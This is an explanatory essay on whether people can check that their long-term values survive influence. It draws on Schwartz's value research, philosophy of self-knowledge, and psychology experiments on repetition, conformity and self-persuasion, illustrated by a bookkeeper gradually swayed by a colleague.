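# Whether people can verify that their own long-term values remain intact under influence

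## What are values, and what would it mean for them to stay intact?

Values are broad, lasting goals or principles, such as honesty, security or independence, that guide a person's judgments across many situations. Psychologists measure them with questionnaires and follow how they change over a life. Philosophers ask which of those changes a person could still regard as their own. Both inquiries bear on whether people can tell if they still care about the same things after years among employers, partners, advertisers, political movements and, lately, conversational AI systems. People have no record of their values comparable to a bank statement, and it is not obvious what such a record would list.

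### Values and what surrounds them

Ruth keeps the books at a building firm. She notices that Dennis, a colleague and old friend, has claimed expenses for hotel nights he spent at home. She believes the claims are false. This is a *factual belief*, and the hotel could prove her wrong. Honesty and loyalty are two of her *values*. She held both long before she saw the receipts, and they also guide her in her marriage and when she files her taxes. When they conflict, she usually gives honesty more weight, and this relative weight is a *value priority*. She also dislikes the firm's anonymous reporting line, which she finds sneaky. This is an *attitude*, a favourable or unfavourable view of a specific thing. She concludes that approving the claims would be wrong, which is a *moral judgment*, a verdict on a particular act.

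Attitudes and moral judgments are closely related, but people can hold one without the other. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe someone who dislikes rollercoasters but sees nothing immoral in them, and someone who has always liked steak but will probably not order it after deciding that eating animals is wrong.

Suppose that a year later Ruth approves a similar claim. A colleague watching her could not tell whether she had come to put loyalty first or knew something about this claim that the colleague did not. Her conduct is visible, but everyone, including Ruth, has to infer the values behind it.

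### Schwartz's circle and how answers become priorities

Psychologists most often make that inference using questionnaires based on a theory of ten basic values. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes the ten by the goal each expresses. Power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation (novelty and excitement) and self-direction mostly concern a person's own interests. Benevolence is care for the people one deals with often, and universalism extends that care to all people and to nature. The other three are tradition, conformity and security.

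Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle because acting on one value helps or hinders others. Pursuing success fits with seeking power but is hard to combine with looking after a friend who needs help. Neighbouring values on the circle share motives, and opposite values conflict. The circle therefore has two axes, one from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism), and the other from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 countries.

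The circle is useful for tracking change because when one value becomes more important, its opposites usually become less so. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* (Foad, Maio and Hanel, 2020) draws this pattern from earlier studies, then shows that people's own accounts of how they have changed often lack it. In the paper's first study, 124 British undergraduates rated how important values had been to them, were now and would be in the future. Those who rated honesty and equality alongside wealth and power reported that both groups had become more important and would become more important still. Priorities are relative, so they cannot all rise together even if every rating does.

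Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, describes how to get from ratings to priorities. Respondents to his 21-item questionnaire read short portraits, for example of a woman who finds it important to be very successful and likes to impress others. They mark how much this person is like them, on six steps from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Some people mark high for nearly everything, so researchers often subtract each respondent's own average:

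priority of a value = mean rating of that value's portraits − mean rating of all portraits

Suppose Ruth averages 5.5 on benevolence and 4.5 overall, while Dennis averages 5 and 3.5. Ruth's rating is higher, but benevolence stands out more among Dennis's values because it is 1.5 above his overall mean and only 1.0 above hers. Because the overall mean is subtracted, Ruth's benevolence score can also change when her benevolence answers don't. If she later rates the other nine values higher and her overall mean rises to 4.9, the score drops from 1.0 to 0.6.

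Each of the ten values is also broad. Schwartz lists "honest" and "loyal" together under benevolence, so Ruth could reverse the priority that decides her dilemma and still get the same score. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) sets out a later scheme of nineteen values that divides benevolence into being dependable and being caring, but honesty and loyalty do not fit neatly into those two categories.

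### Lasting rankings, passing priorities and new facts

A questionnaire of this kind aims to measure what matters to a person in general, which can differ from what matters to her at a given moment. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, call the general dispositions "value traits" and the goals that guide a single act "value states". Someone who prizes benevolence is more sensitive to occasions that call for it, but she does not always act benevolently. While Dennis is in hospital, Ruth might think mostly about loyalty for a week without changing how she usually ranks her values.

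Single acts are poor guides to that ranking. Skimina and colleagues asked 703 people in Poland how often they had done each of 209 everyday things, and compared the answers with their value scores. Giving money to charity correlated at 0.05 with valuing equality and protection for all people, which is almost no relation. Pooling the ten acts most closely tied to each value raised the correlations to between 0.25 and 0.45. *Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States*, which sampled 13,873 acts in real time, reports that momentary values formed Schwartz's circle only for voluntary acts.

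Momentary priorities can also shift and shift back within the hour. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 US adults wrote advice on three dilemmas, one of them about a better-paid job in another city and a partner who liked the current city. They filled in a short form of the portrait questionnaire after each dilemma. Before advising on the second, three-quarters of them discussed it with an AI model instructed not to recommend anything, and the rest read a fixed AI-written text. Compared with those who read the text, those who talked with the model moved 0.31 to 0.43 points toward personal interests on the six-point scale. By the third dilemma the difference was close to zero. This brief shift doesn't show that what these people care about in life changed. The study also didn't test whether a hundred such conversations would have a lasting effect.

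Ruth's verdict may change for an even more innocent reason. Suppose she learns that she misread the dates and Dennis was at the hotel after all. She approves the claims because she has corrected a factual mistake, and she values honesty as much as she did before.

*Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2019) showed that beliefs can reverse a value's effect. For example, a person who cares about nature will favour electric cars if she believes they are cleaner and oppose them if she believes they do harm. In one part of the experiment, with 1,724 people, participants read about an immigrant applying for an IT job. When the description mentioned discrimination he had suffered, people who cared more about equality and justice were keener to hire him. Each extra point on the value scale went with a 0.46-point increase in support for hiring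 him, measured on a seven-point scale. When the description instead mentioned accusations of sexual harassment, each extra point went with a 0.32-point decrease. The experiment compared people who read different texts and did not follow anyone through a change of mind, so it supports the point about Ruth only by analogy. Even so, a liar who convinces Ruth that false claims are genuine can get her signature without changing her values.

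Values and beliefs are not always easy to separate. Hanel and colleagues describe research in Brazil, India and the UK in which people named situations where equality matters. Some thought of treating children alike, others of equal pay or of abolishing racism. If Ruth comes to think that honesty forbids lying but permits silence, she may have learned something about honesty, or she may now value something else under the same name. It is hard to say which, and her response to a survey item containing the word "honest" would not show the difference.

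### Three senses of "intact"

Values stay intact in the plainest sense when they are *unchanged in content*, meaning that a person holds the same values in the same order. Ruth put honesty before loyalty at thirty and still does at fifty. This sense concerns how she ranks her own values. *Stick to your role!*, a study of language models that uses measures from psychology, distinguishes whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does from whether he always values it more than benevolence. If an economic slump made everyone in Ruth's town care more about security, her own ranking could change while her place among her neighbours stayed the same.

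Many adults would fail this test over a long enough period. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, which uses 11 years of data from a representative panel, reports continuous change. People who joined the panel before their fifties moved toward a more social-focused profile, and values seem to settle after that age. This kind of gradual change is called value drift. The term is neutral, since a person may drift toward something better.

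"Intact" can also mean changed only in ways the earlier self would accept. Suppose that at thirty Ruth thinks she is rigid and hopes to soften. At fifty she puts loyalty first, which would have pleased her younger self. Her values have changed, but they are intact in this sense.

"Intact" can also mean *not changed by an illegitimate process*, such as manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses a person's judgment or exploits its weaknesses. If Ruth changes her ranking after years of open argument with her sister, her values are still intact in this sense, even if her younger self would have been appalled by the result.

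The awkward case is one where a bad process leads to a welcome outcome. Suppose Dennis wanted a pliable bookkeeper and spent two years making Ruth into one by playing on her guilt and inventing stories about colleagues who had betrayed their friends. Ruth ends up putting loyalty first, as she had hoped to at thirty. Her earlier self would accept the new ranking, but the process that produced it was illegitimate. Philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether the younger Ruth would still accept the ranking if she knew how it came about, and about where legitimate influence ends.

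These meanings call for different evidence. A person can in principle check whether the content of her values has changed by comparing descriptions of them from two different times. To check whether her earlier self would accept a change, she needs some record of what that self would have welcomed, which few people write down. To check the process, she needs a history of how her values changed, which the two descriptions would not contain even if they were accurate.

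### What verification requires

Even verifying that content is unchanged requires a baseline (the earlier state or a record of it), a later measurement, a standard that has not changed in between, and a rule for which differences matter. These are easy to get for a bank balance. The owner has last year's statement and today's, the bank still counts pounds the same way, and a difference of a few pence doesn't matter.

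Keeping the same standard is particularly difficult with values. If Ruth marks "very much like me" beside a portrait of an honest person when she is thirty and again when she is fifty, the two answers mean the same thing only if she still means the same by honesty and judges likeness as strictly as before. Changing the questions can also mislead her. Rahman and colleagues split a 57-item questionnaire into three sets of 19 and tested beforehand that the sets were equivalent to within half a point. Average scores still differed between sets by up to 0.37 points on two of the four broad groups of values, which was about the size of the shift the researchers later found. They could balance this out across 200 participants, but a person retesting herself alone could not, and she might mistake a difference between questions for a change in herself.

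The rule about which differences matter therefore has to allow for measurement error and reflect what the person cares about. Ruth may not mind if her taste for novelty halves, but care a great deal if she becomes slightly less honest.

Ruth may be certain that she is as honest as ever, but her certainty is evidence only if she would probably feel differently had she changed. To verify her honesty, she needs a check that could show she has become less honest. Everyday life provides few such checks. Schwartz (2022) writes that the impact of values on everyday decisions is "rarely conscious", and that values enter awareness when a choice sets one cherished value against another. Someone who goes years without facing such a choice can easily assume that her values have stayed the same.

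Much of the evidence on whether people notice changes in themselves is about attitudes or beliefs, so any conclusion about values has to be inferred from it. Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer basic priorities from particular opinions, because several values may lie behind any one opinion. Someone who names free speech as the nation's most important goal may be tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. He also cites work on a popular four-item scale that sorts people into materialists, who put economic and physical security first, and post-materialists, who favour self-expression. Replacing the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people fell into each group.

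An experiment that shifts an opinion may thus have changed a value, a belief about the facts, or only the answer people give. It is also uncertain evidence about whether people would notice a change in their values. People who miss a change in a specific opinion they gave minutes ago seem unlikely to notice a slow change in a value as abstract as honesty. But Hanel and colleagues note that values matter more than attitudes to how people see themselves. People may therefore monitor their values more closely.

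## Why is it harder to check a value than a fact about one's life?

Suppose Dennis starts giving Ruth a lift to work in January, when she still puts honesty before loyalty. He is funny and argues well, and most mornings he tells her that firms forget people but friends don't, and that anyone who would report a friend over a few receipts has her priorities backwards. No single conversation changes her mind, but by December she would approve the false hotel claims she would have refused in January. She has read about people who changed under a friend's influence without noticing, and over the Christmas break she decides to find out whether this has happened to her.

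### What Ruth can check in an afternoon

Ruth starts with her job. Her payslips show the same post and pay as a year ago, and the payroll office keeps its own copies. Her savings have grown from £14,200 in January to £15,100 now. The nurse at her surgery measured her blood pressure at 128 over 82 last winter and 131 over 80 this month, and attributes the difference to ordinary variation. Her friendships take longer to check. She rings the four people she would turn to in a crisis, and all four are as warm as ever. This check is less reliable than the others, because a friend who has cooled may be too polite to say so. Still, whether Ruth has kept her friends depends largely on them, so she can check by asking.

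Everything passes, and she would probably have found out if something had gone wrong, because each check has a baseline and a standard that did not change over the year. Dennis might have persuaded her that she was rich, but her bank statement would still show £15,100.

To check her values, she would need to compare how she would have settled a conflict between honesty and loyalty in January with how she would settle a similar one today. She has no record of either, so she does what most people would do and asks herself whether honesty still comes first.

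She might answer that it does and be mistaken about her current priorities. Or she might answer that loyalty comes first and always has, which would be true of her in December but not in January.

### The judge is part of what she judges

If Ruth misreads a bank statement, her husband or the bank can read it again and correct her. When she asks herself whether she still values honesty as she used to, she relies on her own judgment. If the year of conversations in the car with Dennis changed how she weighs honesty, it may also have changed what she notices when she looks for a change.

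Ludwig Wittgenstein described a position close to hers in a remark about language. He imagined someone who gives a sign its meaning by attending to something inside herself that nobody else can observe. When she uses the sign again later, her only test of whether she is using it correctly is whether it seems correct to her. Wittgenstein wrote that then "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and it no longer makes sense to talk of being right. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* explains that a word has a meaning only if some uses of it are correct and others incorrect, and this speaker has no way to distinguish them.

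Ruth can't rule out a change in her priorities by checking whether they feel like her own, because a changed priority can feel that way too. Wittgenstein concludes that the speaker of a private language has nothing to get right or wrong, but Ruth's case doesn't support a conclusion that strong. There is a fact about what she would have done with those claims in January, although she can't discover it from how things seem to her in December. She also shares the word "honesty" with her neighbours, who can tell her when she misuses it.

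Even if Ruth notices that her values have changed, she has to judge the change by her new values. Suppose she finds an old email in which she refused to sign a colleague's dubious claim, and realises she would sign it now. She would decide whether this matters using her December priorities, by which a little dishonesty for a friend's sake is a fair exchange. She would want £5,000 back if Dennis had stolen it, but if he has talked her out of putting honesty first, she may not want to return to her old priorities.

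### Asking what one values by asking what is valuable

Even if nothing distorted Ruth's judgment, her answer would tend to be about the present. *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* (Gertler, 2011) discusses an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Someone who wants to know whether he believes there will be a third world war thinks about the world, just as he would if asked whether there will be such a war, rather than searching his mind for the belief. Philosophers call beliefs *transparent* in this sense, because a person looks through the belief to what it is about. The philosopher Richard Moran ties transparency to rational agency. On his account, a person who reports a belief commits herself to its truth, and if she could not report it by thinking about the subject matter, she would be estranged from her own mind.

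Alex Byrne turned the idea into a rule:

If p, believe that you believe that p.

To follow it, Ruth first works out whether p is true. If she looks out of the window and judges that it is raining, she concludes that she believes it is raining. Her conclusion about herself is correct even if the water came from a neighbour's hose, because she now believes it is raining.

Gertler objects that the procedure can create the belief it reports. Ruth may have had no view about the weather before anyone asked. Gertler compares Byrne's rule with a rule for finding out whether one's toes are wiggling: try to wiggle them and, if that works, believe that they are wiggling. The resulting belief is true, but the toes may have been still when the question came up.

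Applying this to values takes an extra step. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) notes that Evans may not have meant his method to reach beyond belief, though several philosophers have since tried to extend it. For desires, Eric Schwitzgebel suggests a rule like "If X is good, believe that you want X". A version for values might tell Ruth to believe that she puts loyalty first if loyalty deserves to come first. This rule is less reliable than Byrne's, because people can judge that something deserves their devotion and remain unmoved by it. But Ruth is likely to follow it. She thinks about Dennis, the receipts and a firm that would hardly miss the money, concludes that the friendship matters more, and reports that she puts loyalty first. Her report may be an accurate account of her judgment in December, but it contains no information about her values in January.

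Gertler considers beliefs that people hold without ever having thought about them, such as that there are no bicycles on the moon. Asking the question can reveal such a belief if the person draws only on evidence she already had. To recover her January ranking in the same way, Ruth would have to weigh honesty against loyalty using only what she had in January, leaving out everything Dennis has said since. After some two hundred car journeys, she can't tell which considerations came from him. Even if she could set his arguments aside, she would still weigh the rest with whatever sensitivities she had developed over the year.

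Some self-knowledge comes from memory rather than from looking outward. Gertler points out that someone can learn what she believes by remembering what she told a friend that morning. Similarly, Ruth may remember telling her sister in January that she could never cover for a cheat. That memory would be evidence of her attitude in January, although people often recall their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were.

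Transparency may also help explain why Ruth noticed nothing during the year. She rarely thought about how she ranked her values. She thought about Dennis and the receipts, and over time the receipts came to seem petty. A change in her priorities can therefore feel to her like a clearer view of the situation. Sometimes her view has become clearer, but she can't tell from the feeling alone whether it has.

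### Doubts about the present answer

Ruth may not even know what she values in December. In *Self-Ignorance*, Schwitzgebel accepts that the outward-looking method works for trivial attitudes, such as preferring vanilla ice cream to chocolate, and for a belief about April rain in California. But he thinks people know their central values poorly, and uses himself as an example. He sincerely says he values family over work, but he leaves early for the office and comes home late, his mind wanders to philosophy on family holidays, and his own rising prestige elates him more than his son's successes at school. If a value consists in such patterns of action and feeling, a sincere statement is only part of the evidence for it, and the speaker may judge the rest poorly.

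Schwitzgebel also doubts people's judgments about their own conscious experience. He asks readers to picture the front of their house and say whether the chimney stays vivid while they attend to the door, or whether every part of the image has a definite colour. Many find this surprisingly hard. Some people describe their mental images as being as detailed as eyesight and others say they have none, yet by his account a century of research found no consistent difference in how well the two groups perform tasks such as mentally rotating a shape. He grants that the images might differ without affecting performance. Still, people who struggle to describe a picture in their mind have little reason to trust a quick inward look at something as diffuse as honesty.

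Peter Carruthers gives a reason to expect such errors. He argues in *How we know our own minds* (2009) that people learn about their own attitudes by using the same ability they use to read other minds. They have more evidence in their own case, including bodily sensations that nobody else feels, but they still have to interpret it. If he is right, Ruth's conviction that she is an honest person is, like her opinion of Dennis, an interpretation of evidence, and she has a stake in the conclusion.

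This view faces a well-known objection, which Boghossian raised against an older version of it in *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989). Someone who thinks that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias knows at once that she has thought it, before the thought could have affected anything she did, so inference from behaviour can't explain how she knows. Carruthers has more room to reply because he allows the mind to interpret inner evidence as well as outward conduct. In any case, the example concerns only passing thoughts. Ruth wants to know about a lasting priority, and noticing herself think that honesty matters won't establish that she gives it much weight.

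The sceptics may still overstate their case. *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) notes that research showing that people are often ignorant of their own minds does not show that they are ignorant most of the time. Ruth's answer about December is still evidence, but it is weak, and she has no good way to tell by introspection how weak it is.

### When the thought changes and the feeling doesn't

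Philosophers have also described cases in which the content of a person's thoughts changes without the person feeling any difference. These cases assume *externalism*, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. The best-known illustration of externalism is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and taps contain a different chemical compound that looks, tastes and otherwise seems just like water. When people there say "water", they mean that compound.

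In Tyler Burge's version of the thought experiment, secret agents move a sleeping man, Oscar, from Earth to Twin Earth, where he carries on as usual. At first his word "water" still refers to the liquid on Earth. After he has lived long enough among the new liquid and the people who talk about it, the word comes to refer to that liquid instead, and his thoughts change with it. In a passage quoted in the lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004), Burge says that such a person would have "no signs of the differences in his thoughts".

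Boghossian used this story to make an argument about memory. After the switch, Oscar can't tell whether last year's thoughts were about water or about the other liquid. But he has forgotten nothing, and a person who knows something and forgets nothing should still know it later. Boghossian concludes that, if externalism is true, Oscar didn't know what he was thinking even at the time. Boghossian presents this as a paradox to be solved, and does not seriously doubt that people know their own minds.

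Burge's defence relies on judgments that make themselves true. If Oscar judges "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet", he can't be wrong, because making the judgment involves thinking that water is wet. Boghossian replies that this covers very little. Someone can judge that she wants something without wanting it, and the guarantee doesn't extend to judgments about a thought she had even a moment ago. A value is a lasting state, more like a desire than a passing thought, so Burge's guarantee would not cover Ruth's judgment about honesty even in December.

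However, slow switching is a misleading model of Ruth's case in an important respect. Oscar behaves after the switch exactly as he would have at home, and nobody could detect the change without investigating his surroundings. Ruth now signs claims that she would once have refused. She also knows that she spent a year talking to Dennis, while Oscar doesn't know that he has moved. Her problem also doesn't depend on externalism, which many philosophers reject or accept only in part.

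The analogy holds better for a narrower point. In the debate that followed, some philosophers distinguished knowing what one is thinking now from *comparative knowledge*, the ability to tell that thought apart from others it could be confused with. Oscar may know what he is thinking but lack comparative knowledge. Similarly, Ruth could know exactly what she values in December without knowing whether she valued the same things in January.

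The parallel is closest where the meaning of a word shifts. In the encyclopedia's everyday example, British and American speakers use "chicory" and "endive" the opposite way round, so someone who moves between the two countries could gradually come to mean the other plant without noticing. Suppose that Dennis and his friends call a person honest if she never lies to her friends, and that over a year Ruth slips into their usage. She could truthfully say "I put honesty first" in both January and December, but mean something different by "honesty" each time. On one disputed theory of memory, recollections take their content from the surroundings in which a person recalls them, so even her memory of having always prized honesty would take on the new meaning. Burge disagrees and holds that memory preserves the old meaning.

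Boghossian also imagines a currency in which every coin has the same metal, size and design, and a coin's worth depends only on which mint produced it. Nobody could tell a five-cent coin from a ten-cent coin by examining it. He is arguing about the contents of thoughts, but the legitimacy of a value also depends on its history. Two bookkeepers might put loyalty first with equal conviction, one after years of open argument with her sister and the other after a colleague exploited her guilt. Neither could tell where her conviction came from by examining how strongly or sincerely she holds it.

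Some philosophers dismiss the example of being moved to another planet in one's sleep because it doesn't happen. They say that a person can know something if she can rule out the relevant alternatives, even if she can't rule out every far-fetched one. Boghossian answers that relevance depends on the circumstances, not on what the person suspects. If a lot of counterfeit money is circulating, someone holding a coin must be able to rule out a fake before she knows that it is genuine, even if she has never heard of the forgeries. After a year of daily persuasion, a change in Ruth's priorities is a relevant alternative in this sense, and her confidence that nothing has changed does not rule it out.

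### Conduct, unchanged values and faulty memories

Ruth can also look for evidence outside her own mind, which the arguments so far have not considered. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel describes valuing one's marriage as, at root, living a certain way, which includes putting time into working through tensions and being willing to compromise one's career, as well as saying that the marriage matters. If valuing honesty is similar, other people can see evidence of it. Ruth's firm keeps its expense claims, so she could go through them and find, say, that she queried eleven in the year before the car journeys and two in the year since.

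This is the best reply to the arguments above, and it undermines the claim that values have no outside record. But the record is harder to interpret than a bank statement. Ruth may have queried fewer claims because staff had learned to fill in the form. A single act is weak evidence of a person's values, so she would need to look at many and choose which ones to count. Schwitzgebel judged himself by his hours in committee meetings, the appointments he forgot and the special favours he asked of editors. He came out worse than he had hoped, and he warns that he could have cherry-picked other measures that made him look good. Ruth would face the same temptation with her expense forms, and if she now thinks small false claims are harmless, she may not count them as dishonest. Colleagues or relatives could do the counting for her, but they would also have to interpret what they saw.

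Another reply is that values rarely all change at once, so Ruth can use the ones that stayed the same to examine the one that changed. Dennis worked on her loyalty but not on her sense of fairness. She might imagine a clerk in another firm who covers for a friend's false claims and lets a labourer take the blame. If she condemns the clerk and then remembers what she would sign for Dennis, she has found a conflict to investigate without having to know beforehand which value had changed.

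Finding no conflict would be less informative. Values that share a motive may shift together, and some unchanged values may be compatible with both honesty and loyalty. Her care for the people close to her, for instance, could support telling Dennis the truth or protecting him from its consequences. She might also resolve the clerk's case by deciding that the only thing wrong with it concerned the labourer. The method works best when a change has been quick and limited to a few values, and it would work poorly if Dennis had spent ten years influencing her whole outlook.

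Facts about one's life can also be hard to know. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked philosophy professors what share of their students' emails they answered, and about two-thirds said 98% or more. When the researchers sent them emails that appeared to come from undergraduates, this group answered 64%, while those who had given lower estimates answered 57%. The professors' self-reports accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in their actual responses.

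The study undermines any argument that people know facts about themselves but only guess at their values. But it also shows how facts can be easier to check. A professor who distrusts his estimate can compare his inbox with his sent messages, and the count won't depend on how conscientious he believes he is. Ruth might remember her savings no better than her values, but she can correct her memory of her savings with a bank statement. To correct her memory of her values, she would have to gather and interpret a range of evidence herself.

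### Kind or degree?

The philosopher Quassim Cassam contrasts "substantial" self-knowledge, such as knowledge of one's values or character, with knowing that one wants a gin and tonic. *What Do You Really Want?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, calls the latter strikingly mundane. According to *Affective Forecasting and Substantial Self-Knowledge*, Cassam sees this as a difference of degree, on a continuum from knowing that one believes it is raining to knowing that one is generous, and allows that some beliefs and desires are also fairly hard to know.

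The difference between checking a value and checking a fact is similarly one of degree for Ruth, as long as she is asking only whether her ranking has changed. Her bank balance is easy to verify, her friendships are harder, and her honesty is harder still because the evidence for it is scattered and can be read in several ways. Better records would narrow the gap. If she had written down in January how she would handle six awkward situations, and then handled six similar ones in December, she might know more about her honesty than about whether an old friend still likes her.

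Checking a value becomes different in kind from checking a fact when Ruth asks whether the change in her values is acceptable. A bank statement shows how much money she has, whatever she thinks of money. Detailed records of her conduct could establish that she now puts loyalty first, but she would still have to decide whether she had lost something or grown up a little, and she would decide using priorities shaped by the year in the car. She could ask her sister, whom Dennis had not influenced, but her sister would judge by her own values, which might differ from the ones Ruth held in January.

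## How can influence shift values without being felt as influence?

Ruth knew that Dennis was arguing with her, and she could have argued back. Other things that happened in the car may not have seemed like influence. He made the same few remarks most mornings and was good company while he made them. He was also doing her a favour, and she sometimes took his side aloud to be agreeable. Psychologists have tested the effects of each of these, mostly on attitudes towards things such as products, policies or strangers. Fewer experiments have measured the effects on values.

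### Repetition and good company

People tend to like what is familiar. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people invented words, characters resembling Chinese writing and photographs of strangers, some once or twice and others up to 25 times. People gave higher ratings to the ones they had seen more often, although they had learned nothing about them. One common explanation of this *mere exposure effect* is that familiar things are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for liking.

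People also give more weight to reasons they hear repeated. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) asked 84 people to imagine choosing a new flatmate and played them a recording about four applicants. Applicant D had six good points and two bad ones, and applicant B had three of each. The recording repeated some points in slightly different words, so listeners heard seven favourable remarks about B and three unfavourable ones, while D's faults came up twice each. People who received every point once gave D about 60 out of 100 and B about 46. Those who heard the repetitions gave B 56 and D 55.

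Fiedler and colleagues explain this as ordinary learning. Each time a listener hears a favorable remark about someone, her opinion of that person rises a little and the remark becomes easier to remember. To correct for repetition, she would have to notice that a remark was a repeat and discount it, which people rarely do. If Ruth is like these listeners, hearing a hundred times that firms forget people may affect her much as several separate arguments would. But the listeners rated strangers minutes after hearing about them, and the experiment didn't test whether repetition can reorder a person's values.

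Dennis's jokes might matter too, through *evaluative conditioning*. When a person repeatedly encounters something neutral together with something she likes or dislikes, her view of the neutral thing shifts in the same direction. Olson and Fazio (2001) had people watch a stream of images for a target. Among the other images, one Pokémon character kept appearing beside pleasant words and pictures, and another beside unpleasant ones. People later preferred the first character, apparently without having noticed the pairings.

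Researchers still dispute whether the effect requires awareness of the pairings. Moran and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 1,478 adults. A small effect remained when they used the original study's test to exclude people who had noticed the pairings, but it disappeared when they used any of three other tests. The dispute matters less to Ruth than it may seem, because a person can notice a pairing without noticing its effect. She knows that Dennis is at his funniest when he talks about friendship, but she may never have suspected that the fun makes loyalty more attractive to her.

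### Agreement with other people

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing several of Asch's accomplices give the same wrong answer. They agreed with the accomplices about a third of the time, though people judging alone almost never made the mistake. Many could see which line matched, so they knew they were giving way.

An older experiment is closer to Ruth's situation. A stationary point of light in a dark room seems to drift, and Muzafer Sherif (1935) asked people to estimate how far it moved. In groups their estimates converged, and people who later judged alone mostly kept to the group's figure. Nothing they could see contradicted that figure, so they had no sign that they had yielded. People weighing honesty against loyalty also have little to check their judgment against, whereas Asch's subjects could see which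 lines matched.

Other people's priorities can also shift measured values. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change what people value. In one of them, by Maio and colleagues, participants ranked their values and then saw an invented average ranking for their peers that put one group of values at the top. They read a short essay about those values and wrote down why their peers might consider them important. Those values became more important to the participants, and the values on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle became less important. Because the participants also read and wrote about the values, the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the peers' ranking alone.

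People can pick up values this way from someone they admire, without any argument. In another experiment in the review, people watched scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who gives up his possessions and goes to live in Alaska. Afterwards they gave more importance to universalism and less to conservation values than before. The changes were around half a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores typically vary), and larger than among people who did a puzzle instead. Bardi and Goodwin's *The Dual Route to Value Change* cites research in which new employees' values changed as they spent time with mentors at work. A newcomer hears her mentor interpret one situation after another in terms of the same value, and begins to do the same.

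### Arguing a position and coming to hold it

People also persuade themselves. In 1954 Irving Janis and Bert King asked male students to each give a short talk on one of three topics and listen to other students' talks on the other two. Speakers worked from a prepared outline and spoke as if they sincerely held its view. On two of the topics, the speakers' opinions moved further towards the view presented than the listeners' did. Janis and King suspected that improvising helped persuade the speakers. A speaker who has to fill out an outline chooses examples and arguments that he finds convincing, and he has little reason to resist them because they are his own.

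Explaining an opinion they never held can also shift people's attitudes without their noticing the influence. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) describe secretly altering people's answers to political questions. The participants' attitudes moved towards the altered answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among those whom the researchers had also asked for supporting arguments.

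Both experiments measured opinions on particular topics, but self-persuasion can also change values. Arieli and colleagues, whose work Russo and colleagues describe, designed a half-hour session to make people value care for others more. Participants read evidence that helping others is good for the helper and more common than most people think. They ticked off common acts of kindness and described a time they had helped someone. Finally, they wrote an essay to convince a panel of reviewers that benevolence is important. Self-transcendence values rose by about half a standard deviation, and an experiment that measured them again after four weeks still found an effect of 0.43. The session combined several methods, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the essay.

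Bardi and Goodwin point out that a person who persuades herself concludes that she had been wrong about her priorities and that the value she has just defended mattered to her all along, so she doesn't think her values are changing. Suppose Ruth's sister calls to complain about a colleague who covers for his friends, and Ruth, partly for the sake of argument, defends him with some of Dennis's reasons and a few better ones of her own. If she ends the call more sympathetic to loyalty, she may well feel that she has discovered something about herself.

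### Confronting people with conflicts among their values

The best-known method of deliberately changing people's values makes them examine those values. The psychologist Milton Rokeach thought most people have contradictions in their values and attitudes that they have never noticed. His method was to show people these contradictions, so that dissatisfaction with themselves would lead them to change.

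McLellan (1974), *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, a doctoral thesis from Rokeach's research programme, describes a procedure for changing students' values. A student ranks 18 values, including freedom and equality, first for himself and then as he thinks other students would. He then sees their actual average ranking, with freedom second and equality tenth, and the experimenter comments that students apparently care much more about their own freedom than about anyone else's. Next, the student says how he feels about civil rights and sees a second table, in which opponents of civil rights rank freedom high and equality very low. The experimenter says that such people seem to think only their own freedom is important. The student then compares his own ranking with the tables. If he thinks of himself as fair-minded but has put equality twelfth, he can resolve the contradiction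 by moving equality up the list.

McLellan randomly divided 300 students into five groups to test which parts of the procedure matter. Four weeks later, students who went through the full procedure ranked equality 1.87 places higher than a control group did. When the experimenter showed the tables but left students to interpret them, the difference was only about a quarter of a place, too small to distinguish from chance. Interpretation without information about other students had no greater effect. The effect apparently depended on both the comparison with other students and someone drawing the unflattering conclusion.

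In an earlier experiment of Rokeach's, the change in values was still measurable 15 to 17 months after a single session. The researchers observed behaviour for up to 21 months and found that students who had taken part were more likely than the control group to do things like join the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation.

The students knew they were looking at their values, but not that anyone was trying to change them. McLellan told his students he wanted their reactions to some tests and ideas. When he called them back to measure the change, he said he had improved the tests using their comments. Bardi and Goodwin report that in Rokeach's studies, values changed about as much in people who doubted the information or rejected the interpretation of their ranking as in people who accepted them. They infer that the procedure also sets off automatic processes. If so, Ruth could think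 Dennis's criticism was unfair and still be changed by it.

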